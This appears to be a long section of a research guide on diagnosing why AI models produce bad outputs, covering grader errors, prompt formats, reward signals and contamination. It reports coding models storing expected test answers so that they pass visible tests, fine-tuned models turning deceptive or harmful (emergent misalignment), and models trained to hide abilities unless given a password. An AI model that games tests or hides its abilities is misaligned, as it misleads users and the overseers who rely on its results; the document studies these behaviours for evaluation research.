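Programming tests create a similar incentive. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of any list and includes three tests. A program that stores the three expected answers will pass, but it won't work for other lists. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes a tension in coding models between the incentive to perform well and the limits that alignment training is meant to impose. This tension can lead models to exploit signals in the prompt against their developers' intentions.

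A researcher can find out whether the model could have written a general solution by removing the tests from the prompt and checking the new code on hidden ones. If the model now writes a general solution, it had the ability, and the visible tests led it to store the answers instead. If it fails, storing the answers may have been the best it could do.

A researcher could separately test whether the model can tell that the user would object by showing it the program in a new conversation and asking whether it does what the user requested. If the model correctly rejects the program, it can recognise the problem, at least when asked, but this doesn't show that it considered the user's wishes while writing the code. Working notes from the original task that mentioned the likely objection would be stronger evidence that it did.

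### Lost ability that looks like a change in behaviour

The opposite mistake is to infer a new preference when a model has only lost an ability. This matters in research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in other areas. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. But if a fine-tuned model gives bad medical advice, it may just have become worse at medicine.

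Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate the two. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. For each behaviour, the score is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

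shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5.

Each model was also tested on science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following to detect lost ability. A result was flagged as possibly confounded if the average score fell by more than 5 percentage points while misalignment rose. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for six of the eight models. Coherence is the share of responses that made sense.

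| Model | Misalignment shift | Change in capability, points | Change in coherence, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral had the largest shift and the largest loss of capability, so Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its score may reflect lost ability. They note that Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability but shifted far less. Llama is a more useful comparison because it shifted substantially while losing little capability.

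The separate scores for each behaviour also help. Ministral's shift was 0.73 for hallucination, which lost knowledge could partly explain. But the shift was also 0.64 for both dangerous content and abusive language, and lost knowledge doesn't explain abusive language well.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a matched control on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, which rules out the topic of the training prompts and the wording of the test questions as the main cause. The capability tests are still necessary to check for lost ability, because training on wrong answers can damage a model's knowledge in a way that training on right answers doesn't.

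The 5-point threshold is a rough guide. A model that lost 14 points in mathematics and nothing on the other two tests would not be flagged, because its average would fall by only 4.7 points. Domingues and colleagues report the three scores separately, so readers can check for this. They also exclude incoherent responses from the behaviour scores, so the results for a model like Qwen3-8B come from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers.

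A shift near zero can also be misleading. Qwen3.8-27B seems to have barely shifted, but the fine-tuning adapters changed the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. Its values may be unusually stable, or the training may have had too little effect on it. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the benchmark can't show how much the shifts would vary between runs.

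## When is the test at fault and not the model?

A test can mark a good output as wrong, which makes a model look less able than it is. It can also show an improvement when the model has learned nothing new. In well-documented cases, researchers have mistaken each of these errors for a finding about a model's ability or preferences.

### An outdated grader

GenEval matched human judgement fairly well when it came out in 2023. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight image models released since 2022. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 judgements. For six of the models, the table shows the share of pictures that GenEval and the human majority each accepted.

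| Model | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval ranks Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people rated Gemini slightly above both. The likely cause is that GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a table differently, the detector classified it as a bench, and GenEval failed the picture.

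The totals for Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched closely because the detector's wrong passes and wrong failures mostly cancelled out. Ghosh and colleagues had found that GenEval disagreed with annotators on 17% of individual images. For newer models, wrong failures outnumber wrong passes. The detector's errors also affect comparisons with models trained on its verdicts. The Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.95 on GenEval, far above Gemini's 0.75, and part of that lead may come only from learning to draw objects in ways the detector recognizes.

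In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. The pictures were made with EPIC, a method that checks each picture against a list of requirements, then edits or redraws it. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the prompt. They warn that 190 out of 227 isn't the rate at which GenEval fails good pictures, since the audit left out the pictures GenEval had passed. GPT-5.5 may also be too lenient, as Bhatnagar's vision-language judges were.

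Mun and colleagues use the audit to support treating GenEval 2 as their main test. On GenEval 2, EPIC scores 71.5, while a method that picks the best of 32 pictures scores 41.6. On the original GenEval, EPIC scores 90.0 and the same method scores 96.4. The audit covers only EPIC's pictures, so it can't show whether GenEval scored them more harshly than the other method's.

### Scores on harder image tests

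GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten requirements. Human judges found that the best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, met 85.3% of individual requirements but fully satisfied only 35.8% of prompts. If each requirement had an independent 85.3% chance of success, the model would fully satisfy about 38% of prompts. Most of the drop could therefore come from mistakes on individual requirements adding up, rather than from a serious problem with combining skills.

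The new benchmark's automatic score has its own bias, because it gives partial credit to pictures that a person would mark wrong. A vision-language model answers one question per requirement, and the prompt-level score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answers. If a picture has ten requirements, and the right answer gets 99% on nine of them and 10% on one that the picture obviously fails, the picture still scores 0.79. This partial credit probably helps explain why Gemini scored 44.6 when people accepted only 31.0% of its pictures. The score is better at ranking pictures, and places a correct one above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time.

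In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) try to make the grader more reliable. To count objects, their program draws a box around each one, asks a vision-language model to check the boxes and then counts them. If it can't draw reliable boxes after several attempts, it leaves the task out of the tested model's score. That avoids some false verdicts but may inflate the scores of models that draw badly, because unreadable text and unrecognisable objects can cause a task to be left out.

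GenOlympiad also shows how a test can mix two skills. Some prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131, require a calculation before drawing. GPT-Image-2.5 fully solved only 6.5% of these tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, it solved 55.8%, so the image model could often draw the result once another model had worked out the details. Rewriting didn't improve the image model's results on spatial reasoning.

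### The wrong prompt format

A chat model is trained on conversations formatted with a template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Some tests leave out the template and measure which answer the model rates as most likely to follow the question as plain text. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tested a chat-tuned Gemma model this way on MMLU. It scored 0.290, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. After they trained it further on plain text about facts that change over time, it scored 0.528.

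Yamamoto and Kawahara think Gemma's score rose because the training made the model behave like an ordinary text predictor again, which suited the test, rather than because it taught the model a great deal. Two separate software libraries gave nearly the same low score, so a bug in one of them is unlikely. The same kind of training lowered Llama 3.1's score from 0.683 to 0.638, which makes a large gain in general knowledge less plausible. Yamamoto and Kawahara don't report Gemma's score with its chat template, which would test their explanation directly.

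But adding the template isn't always right. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared math accuracy on 200 questions with and without the template, keeping the prompt content the same. The template lowered accuracy in all six models.

Relabeling the answer options can change a model's score. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 models on MMLU and accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the option's label. The average score was 42% with the labels A to D and 63% with 1 to 4. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model went from 0% to 64%. A model that knew nothing but followed the format would get about 25% by guessing, so a score of zero points to a formatting problem. Failing to follow the format is a real weakness, but a score lowered by it is a poor measure of how much the model knows.

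### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument about a faulty test began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to nearly zero above a certain size. The models also began to write less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. The Apple researchers suggested that current methods might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

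In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the failures came mainly from the test. His clearest criticism concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test counted every attempt as a failure. The revised Apple paper drops these cases.

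*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable versions. With a boat that holds four, the puzzle can be solved for any number of pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues argue that this boat changes the puzzle too much for it to be a good test of planning. Their result for three pairs remains valid because that version has an 11-move solution, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four moves.

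Lawsen's criticism about length holds only for the largest Hanoi puzzles. A stack of n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, and he estimates 10 tokens per move. Twelve disks would take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, but the limit was 64,000. An earlier version of his comment put the cutoff at six or seven disks because it assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step. He corrected this after readers pointed out the error. The Apple paper now leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks, but accuracy had already collapsed at around eight.

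Lawsen also quotes a model that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This could explain some incomplete answers. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error on eight disks came around move 40 of 255, and stopping early wouldn't explain an illegal move there.

In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they knew the method, but programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and online, and writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out thousands of moves itself.

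### Small errors in long solutions

A model's score can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. The table shows the chance of a perfect Tower of Hanoi solution if the model has the same small risk of error on every move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

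DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18.2% of the time and collapsed at nine. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would give about 18% at eight disks and 3% at nine, so this model's results fit well with small random errors accumulating over many moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar fit on a version of Hanoi with scrambled disk labels, which made memorised solutions less useful. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

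Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1 still failed at a temperature of zero, but this doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model that always picks its most likely token can still pick a wrong one. Their stronger evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. A constant error rate wouldn't produce that pattern, so larger puzzles may also lead the model to choose worse moves or lose track of the disks sooner.

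Giving the models the solution algorithm hardly changed their performance, so finding the algorithm probably wasn't their main difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) uses a test that can locate the problem more precisely. It supplies the best strategy and requires the model to write both its move and the resulting position, so a researcher can tell a bad choice of move from a mistake in updating the board.

Later systems have solved far longer puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the work into single moves and uses voting to catch mistakes. It completed a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A model working alone would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing this. The result depends on the whole system, but it shows that a model that fails a long puzzle in one attempt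 may still be able to do the individual steps.

The Apple paper now supports only the claim that reasoning models from early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures and weak at some short planning puzzles. Its suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning looks implausible now that models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

### Lucky answers

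Pass@k counts lucky guesses as solutions, so a base model may catch up with its trained version at large k partly by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues answered this objection by reading a small number of solutions. In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure for larger tests, CoT-pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one sample has both the right answer and sound reasoning. A language model checked the reasoning. On AIME problems, the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model in CoT-pass@k even at 1,024 samples, although the gap in ordinary pass@k had closed.

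This is a real challenge to the view that training only sharpens existing abilities, but a checker can also accept bad reasoning by chance. If ten of a model's samples reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of such reasoning, at least one of the ten will pass about 40% of the time. A checker that favours polished writing, as some text judges do, would also raise the trained model's score if its solutions read better. Checking each solution several times reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

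### Contamination and random rewards

Training can raise a model's benchmark score even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

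Their first explanation is that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Qwen often wrote Python code in its reasoning, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when they included code. The share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards can strengthen a common habit because GRPO normally stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds about 20% in one round of updates. A token at 1% reaches that cap at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it. Common habits can therefore grow more easily than rare ones, even though one would expect the increases and decreases from random rewards to cancel out on average.

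*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test questions in pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the model completed more than half of them word for word, but it couldn't do this with newer problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards, unlike correct ones, brought no reliable improvement. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall memorised answers. Some of the gain could also come from learning the expected answer format, as Yuan and colleagues' results with boxed answers suggest. Both explanations could be true, and it is unclear how much of the 21.4-point gain each accounts for.

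Contamination also complicates comparing models at large k. Shojaee and colleagues found that models with and without extended reasoning solved about the same share of MATH-500 when given the same token budget, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. The wider gap might reflect a real advantage of reasoning on harder problems, or the weaker models might have memorised more of the older tests. People did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 while the models did worse, which fits contamination but doesn't prove it.

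### Checks for each kind of error

| Possible fault | Check | Result that points to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated grader | Have people label random samples of passes and failures from every model compared | The grader is stricter with one model than with another |
| Wrong format | Run the same questions with and without the chat template, and with different option labels | Scores change sharply or fall well below chance |
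| Output limit | Calculate the length of a full answer, and test single steps from correct positions | Full answers don't fit, or the model gets nearly every single step right |
| Impossible question | Use a solver to produce a valid answer to every question | The solver proves that no answer exists |
| Lucky answers | Score the same samples against wrong answers of the same type, and read the successful solutions | Wrong answers "succeed" nearly as often as right ones |
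| Contamination | Use questions written after the model's training data ends, or generate new ones of equal difficulty | The model does much worse on the new questions |
| Uninformative reward | Train another copy with random rewards, and repeat the experiment on a different model family | Random rewards produce much of the gain |

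## How should a researcher diagnose a bad output?

A researcher can usually trace a bad output to its cause with seven checks. The checks that take the least effort come first, and later ones rely on earlier ones. For example, counting successes means little if the grader is wrong, and comparing a bad output with a good one requires finding a good one, often by drawing more samples. Many cases need only the first four checks.

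Before starting, the researcher should write down what counts as correct and set aside some prompts for the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing test items into three separate sets, with two to five items for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result.

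The separate final set guards against choosing a prompt that scored well by luck. Suppose a model gets half of all questions right whatever the prompt, and a researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 10 questions. If the results are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one prompt will score 8 or more.

### 1. Check the grader by hand

A person should label a random sample of the outputs the grader failed, and another of those it passed, without seeing the grader's verdicts. If the person accepts many of the failures, the test is at fault, as with the purple bear. The samples should cover each skill separately, because a grader may be reliable on counting but poor on colours.

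People can miss a wrong step in a polished solution, so it helps to work out the answer before reading the model's.

The software that runs the model can also cause bad outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may run a degraded version, for example with the wrong chat template or with weights rounded to save memory. Running a few benchmark items and comparing the results with the developer's published scores will catch the worst cases.

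### 2. Draw more samples

A single genuine success shows that a model can produce the output. Failures can only put an upper limit on how often it does so. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

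limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples, all failures | The true success rate is below |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a problem appears in none of n samples, and n is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. The same rule applies to checking a grader. If a person reviews 32 randomly chosen outputs that the grader marked as failures and finds no mistakes, up to 9% of all the outputs it marked as failures could still be mistakes.

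Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan the size of a study. The cancer drug cisplatin causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. A trial needs seven patients, none of whom loses hearing, to show with 90% confidence that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%. A researcher testing a model can likewise decide what success rate would be too low to matter and calculate how many samples to draw.

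The limit applies to one prompt chosen in advance. If a model succeeds 9% of the time on each of 100 prompts, about five of them will show no success in 32 samples, and a researcher who looks only at those five will underestimate the model. When Zhang and Liu drew 128 samples for prompts on which the model had failed 32 times, the prompts with at least one success had success rates between 0.8% and 5.5%.

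Pooling similar prompts gives a tighter upper limit on their average success rate. If a model never succeeds on ten prompts with 32 samples each, the average rate is probably below about 0.9%, though one of the ten could have a higher rate.

If the model produces good outputs fairly often, a user may need only more samples and a reliable checker. Zhang and Liu estimate that using the training reward's detector to pick the best of eight base-model pictures would recover 90% of Flow-GRPO's gain on five skills, but only 41% on position. Because recovery can vary this much, researchers should report results for each skill. They should also check some of the successes for lucky guesses.

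### 3. Vary the prompt and supply part of the solution

If rewording the request fixes the output, the model had the ability and the original prompt didn't bring it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, lists ways to improve a model's performance without retraining it, such as prompts that encourage it to break a task into parts and tools like a Python interpreter. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. But success with an interpreter doesn't show that the model can do the calculation without one.

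If no prompt works, the researcher can supply part of the solution. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, illustrates this with a system that recognises Siamese cats. A detector finds the cat and crops the photograph, then a classifier identifies the breed. When the system gets a photograph wrong, the researcher crops it correctly by hand and reruns the classifier. If the answer is now right, the detector was at fault; otherwise the classifier was. If 90 of 100 errors come from the detector, the researcher should work on the detector.

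For a language model, the researcher can plot Qu's handoff curve and compare the success rate on the whole task with the product of the success rates on each step.

It can also be unclear which part of a system caused an error. Ng describes a badly cropped photograph in which a skilled person could still recognise the cat. Both the detector that cropped the photograph and the classifier could have done better, but the test attributes the error only to the detector.

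### 4. Compare the scores

The researcher gives the reward model the bad output and a known good output for the same prompt. If the reward model scores the bad one higher, the training signal is wrong. If it scores the good one higher, the signal is right for this pair, and the model being trained failed to find or learn the better output.

This test comes from an older distinction in machine translation, where a model scores possible translations and a search procedure looks for the highest-scoring one. The review *Neural Machine Translation (2019)* defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as giving a higher score to a worse translation.

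In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) measured both kinds of error on 2,169 sentences translated from English into German. The usual method, beam search, builds translations word by word and keeps only a few candidates. Stahlberg and Byrne also wrote an exact search that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Each added word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can safely drop any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far.

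| Search method | Sentences where it missed the highest score | Translation quality (BLEU) | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next word | 73.6% | 29.3 | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 candidates | 57.7% | 30.3 | 0% |
| Exact search | 0% | 2.1 | 51.8% |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better. Perfect search ruined the translations because the model scored an empty translation highest for more than half of the sentences. The model is biased towards short outputs because every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A twenty-word translation whose words each have a probability of 70% has a total probability of 0.08%, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.1% would score higher.

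The search errors had been hiding the model errors. In post-training, incomplete learning can hide a bad reward in the same way. Better optimisation would then make the model's outputs worse, so the reward needs fixing before further training.

Ng turned the distinction into a general method, the optimization verification test. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". If it scores the correct sentence higher than its output, the search is at fault; otherwise, the scoring is. Ng recommends repeating this for many errors and counting how many come from each cause. If scoring causes 95% of the errors, even a perfect search would remove only about 5%.

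Another of Ng's examples applies the test to reinforcement learning. A program learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, but lands less smoothly than a human pilot. If the reward function scores the pilot's landing higher, the learning algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward function needs work. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the program's, so a researcher can run the test without knowing the best possible output.

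#### Choosing a fair pair

A fair comparison is between the bad output and a copy with only the mistake corrected. If the good answer comes from a stronger model instead, the reward model may score it higher for its style. When an image has objects on the wrong sides, flipping it left to right often fixes the mistake, as long as the image contains no text.

One good output may also be unrepresentative. *Digging Errors in NMT (2021)* addresses a similar problem in translation by examining a group of top-ranked outputs, not only the highest-scoring one.

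Corrected pairs can mislead even when there are many of them, because training uses outputs sampled from the model being trained. Suppose a reward model scores a corrected answer 0.2 points above the original, but the trained model's own correct answers are often clumsy and score on average 0.5 points below its wrong ones. Training would then make correct answers rarer. The researcher should therefore also score a few dozen of the trained model's own outputs and compare the average scores of the right and wrong ones.

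#### When there is no reward model

With DPO, the researcher can measure what training favoured by comparing probabilities before and after it:

implied reward = β × log(probability after / probability before)

Suppose training lowered the probability of a good answer from 1% to 0.5% and raised that of a bad answer from 10% to 40%. At β = 0.1, the implied rewards are about −0.07 and +0.14, so this stage shifted the model towards the bad answer. If both probabilities had stayed the same, the problem would have come from an earlier stage. The implied rewards measure the effect of the training that took place, which may differ from what the model would have learned from the preference data with more time.

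Each of these probabilities is for one exact wording. A correct answer may have a thousand possible wordings, each less likely than one common wrong answer, even if correct answers are more common overall. Sampling answers before and after training and counting how many are right and wrong avoids this problem.

#### What the comparison leaves open

A model trained on a misdirected reward may also lack the ability to produce the good output, in which case fixing the reward is necessary but not enough, so sampling comes first. If the reward is right and good outputs appear among the samples, the model has probably had too little training or too strong a KL penalty. If no good outputs appear, training has nothing to reinforce on that prompt.

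### 5. Change the reward

A researcher can test a new reward with little compute before training on it by generating 32 outputs per prompt and scoring them with both the old and new rewards. If, across many prompts, the output scored highest by the old reward is wrong and the one scored highest by the new reward is right, the model has the ability and the old reward was hindering it.

In the full experiment, the researcher trains two copies of the model that differ only in the reward, as in the runs that trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a preference score and on a checklist. If only the new reward fixes the failure, the old reward was at least part of the problem. But a model can also learn a new skill from a reward that gives partial credit, so the fix doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

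If neither reward helps, the result is ambiguous, since neither may have had a good output to reinforce.

### 6. Train lightly and test on held-out cases

A small amount of fine-tuning can reveal an ability that prompting does not. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this on language models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning was the most effective way to bring out the ability without the password. This is a good test of the methods because the researchers had trained the models themselves and knew the ability was there. However, a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one the model only half learned.

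An early rise in the score can be misleading, even on held-out test cases. Zhang and Liu trained an image model on 14,000 pictures covering every GenEval skill. Its single-attempt success on prompts with unfamiliar objects rose from 46% to 53%, but at least 97% of that gain came from prompts the base model could already solve. Success on the position skill stayed at 18%.

Failure after light training again gives only a limit, because longer training may succeed. In Zhang and Liu's longer run on position prompts, most of the improvement came after 26,000 pictures. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives other reasons fine-tuning might miss an ability. A model may do better with its own strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, or it may need more examples than the researcher has.

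### 7. Inspect internal states

Probes and steering come last because they take the most work and their results are the hardest to interpret. They are most useful when the earlier checks conflict, or when a developer needs to know which part of a system to repair. A diagnosis based only on a probe is weak, because the model may not use the information the probe detects.

### An invented case: a wrong bill

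In an invented example, a shop asks its chat model for the price of 37 boxes of 24 pens at £3 a pen, with 15% off. The model politely replies that the total is £2,246.40. The right answer is £2,264.40.

The researcher draws 64 samples, and the checker accepts one. The researcher reads the rest by hand and finds another correct reply, which the checker rejected because it gave the total as "£2264.4". Fixing the checker still leaves 62 wrong replies. Only three of the 64 show any working, and both correct replies are among them.

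Next, the researcher asks the model to write out each step, and 54 of 64 replies (84%) are correct. Tested separately, the three steps succeed 98%, 97% and 89% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 85%, almost the same as the rate for the whole problem, so combining the steps isn't a separate difficulty.

The score comparison uses four versions of the reply that differ only in whether they show working and whether the total is right.

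| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Short and wrong | 2.1 |
| Short and right | 2.2 |
| With working, wrong | 1.3 |
| With working, right | 1.4 |

The reward model adds 0.1 points for a correct answer and subtracts 0.8 for showing the working. Comparing only the two short replies would have made the reward look fine.

Before preference training, the model showed its working 71% of the time and was right 60% of the time. At β = 0.2, ideal training on these rewards would cut the share of replies with working to about 6%, close to the three in 64 that the researcher found. Results were similar on 50 other bills, so the drop is unlikely to be specific to this prompt.

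The problem is preference misalignment. The shop can ask for written steps straight away, and the developer should retrain the model with a reward that checks the total. More arithmetic data would probably help little, because the model already does the steps well when it writes them out.

### An invented case: a lamp and a vase

This example is invented too. An image model gets the prompt "a lamp to the right of a vase" and draws the lamp on the left. A person agrees with the detector that the picture is wrong. All 128 samples fail, so the success rate is below 2.3%. Yet 118 of the pictures contain both objects, so drawing them isn't the problem.

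When the researcher reruns the same 128 seeds with "left" in place of "right", 112 pictures are correct. The model puts the lamp on the left whichever word it gets, so this result doesn't show that it can place lamps as instructed. The researcher therefore compares the two pictures from each seed. For 115 seeds, both pictures show both objects, and in 94 of these pairs the lamp is slightly further right when the prompt contains "right". Chance would give about 57, so the word has a weak effect.

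The researcher then starts each picture from a rough sketch with the two objects in the right places, and the model finishes 117 of 128 correctly. This means it can draw the scenes but can't plan their layout from the prompt.

For the score comparison, the researcher flips 100 of the bad pictures left to right. The preference reward used in training scores the correct version higher in 52 of the 100 pairs, which is about chance, while a detector does so in 97. The preference reward therefore can't teach the model where to put the lamp.

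Training on this prompt alone wouldn't work even with a new reward, because the model never succeeds on it. But the model does succeed in 9% of samples on 40 other prompts with "right of", so training on a wider set would have successes to reinforce. The researcher trains a copy of the model on many position prompts without lamps or vases, using the detector as the reward. Success on the original prompt rises from 0 to 31 of 128 new seeds.

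The diagnosis is a capability deficit. The model has the component skills but doesn't combine them, and the mistake didn't lower the reward. The developer should train the model for longer on varied position prompts, with the detector as the reward. If changing the word had never moved the lamp, missing information in the training captions or the text encoder would have been a more likely cause.

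### How published guidance differs

Most published guidance on capability elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, is meant for safety evaluators. They want to know the most a model could do, especially if someone might misuse it, whereas a developer with a bad output wants to know why the model produced it.

The AI Security Institute says that a priority is to avoid underestimating risky capabilities. Its checklist includes a baseline, a pilot study, fixes for egregious failures and a thorough search for better prompts. The Institute also asks researchers to share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat work. These steps overlap with sampling, varying the prompt and light training, and a developer can use them almost unchanged.

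The nonprofit evaluator METR publishes guidelines on which failures evaluators should discount. A spurious failure, such as a refusal or an accidentally shortened prompt, is weak evidence about ability because a small fix would remove it. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that wrongly treating other failures as spurious can make a model look more capable than it is. This mistake may be tolerable in a cautious safety test, but it could lead a developer to work on prompts for months when the model needs new training data.

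These sources are of little use for the score comparison, because an evaluator can measure what a model can do without knowing what its training rewarded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of how a model tends to behave, so a developer has to add both.

A finding that a model can't do something can also go out of date. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release, which is another reason to report how much effort went into eliciting the ability.

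### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Typical signature | Remedy | Wasted effort if misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a primitive | No successes within the budget, and the single step fails even in the middle of a supplied solution | Pre-training or mid-training data that contains the skill, or a better text encoder if the encoder loses the information | Reinforcement learning on samples that all fail |
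| The model has the parts but doesn't combine them | Single steps work, but the whole task succeeds far less often than their product predicts | Worked combinations or easier combined tasks, then reinforcement learning | More practice on single skills the model already has |
| The correct output is rare | A few genuine successes appear, and the reward prefers them | More samples and a checker, or more training with the same reward | New pre-training data for an ability the model already has |
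| Training disfavours the correct output | An earlier version or a different prompt succeeds, and the reward prefers the bad output | A new reward or new preference pairs | More training with the old reward, which makes the failure worse |
| The test is at fault | People accept outputs that the grader rejects | A new test or a corrected grader | Retraining a good model to satisfy a bad grader |
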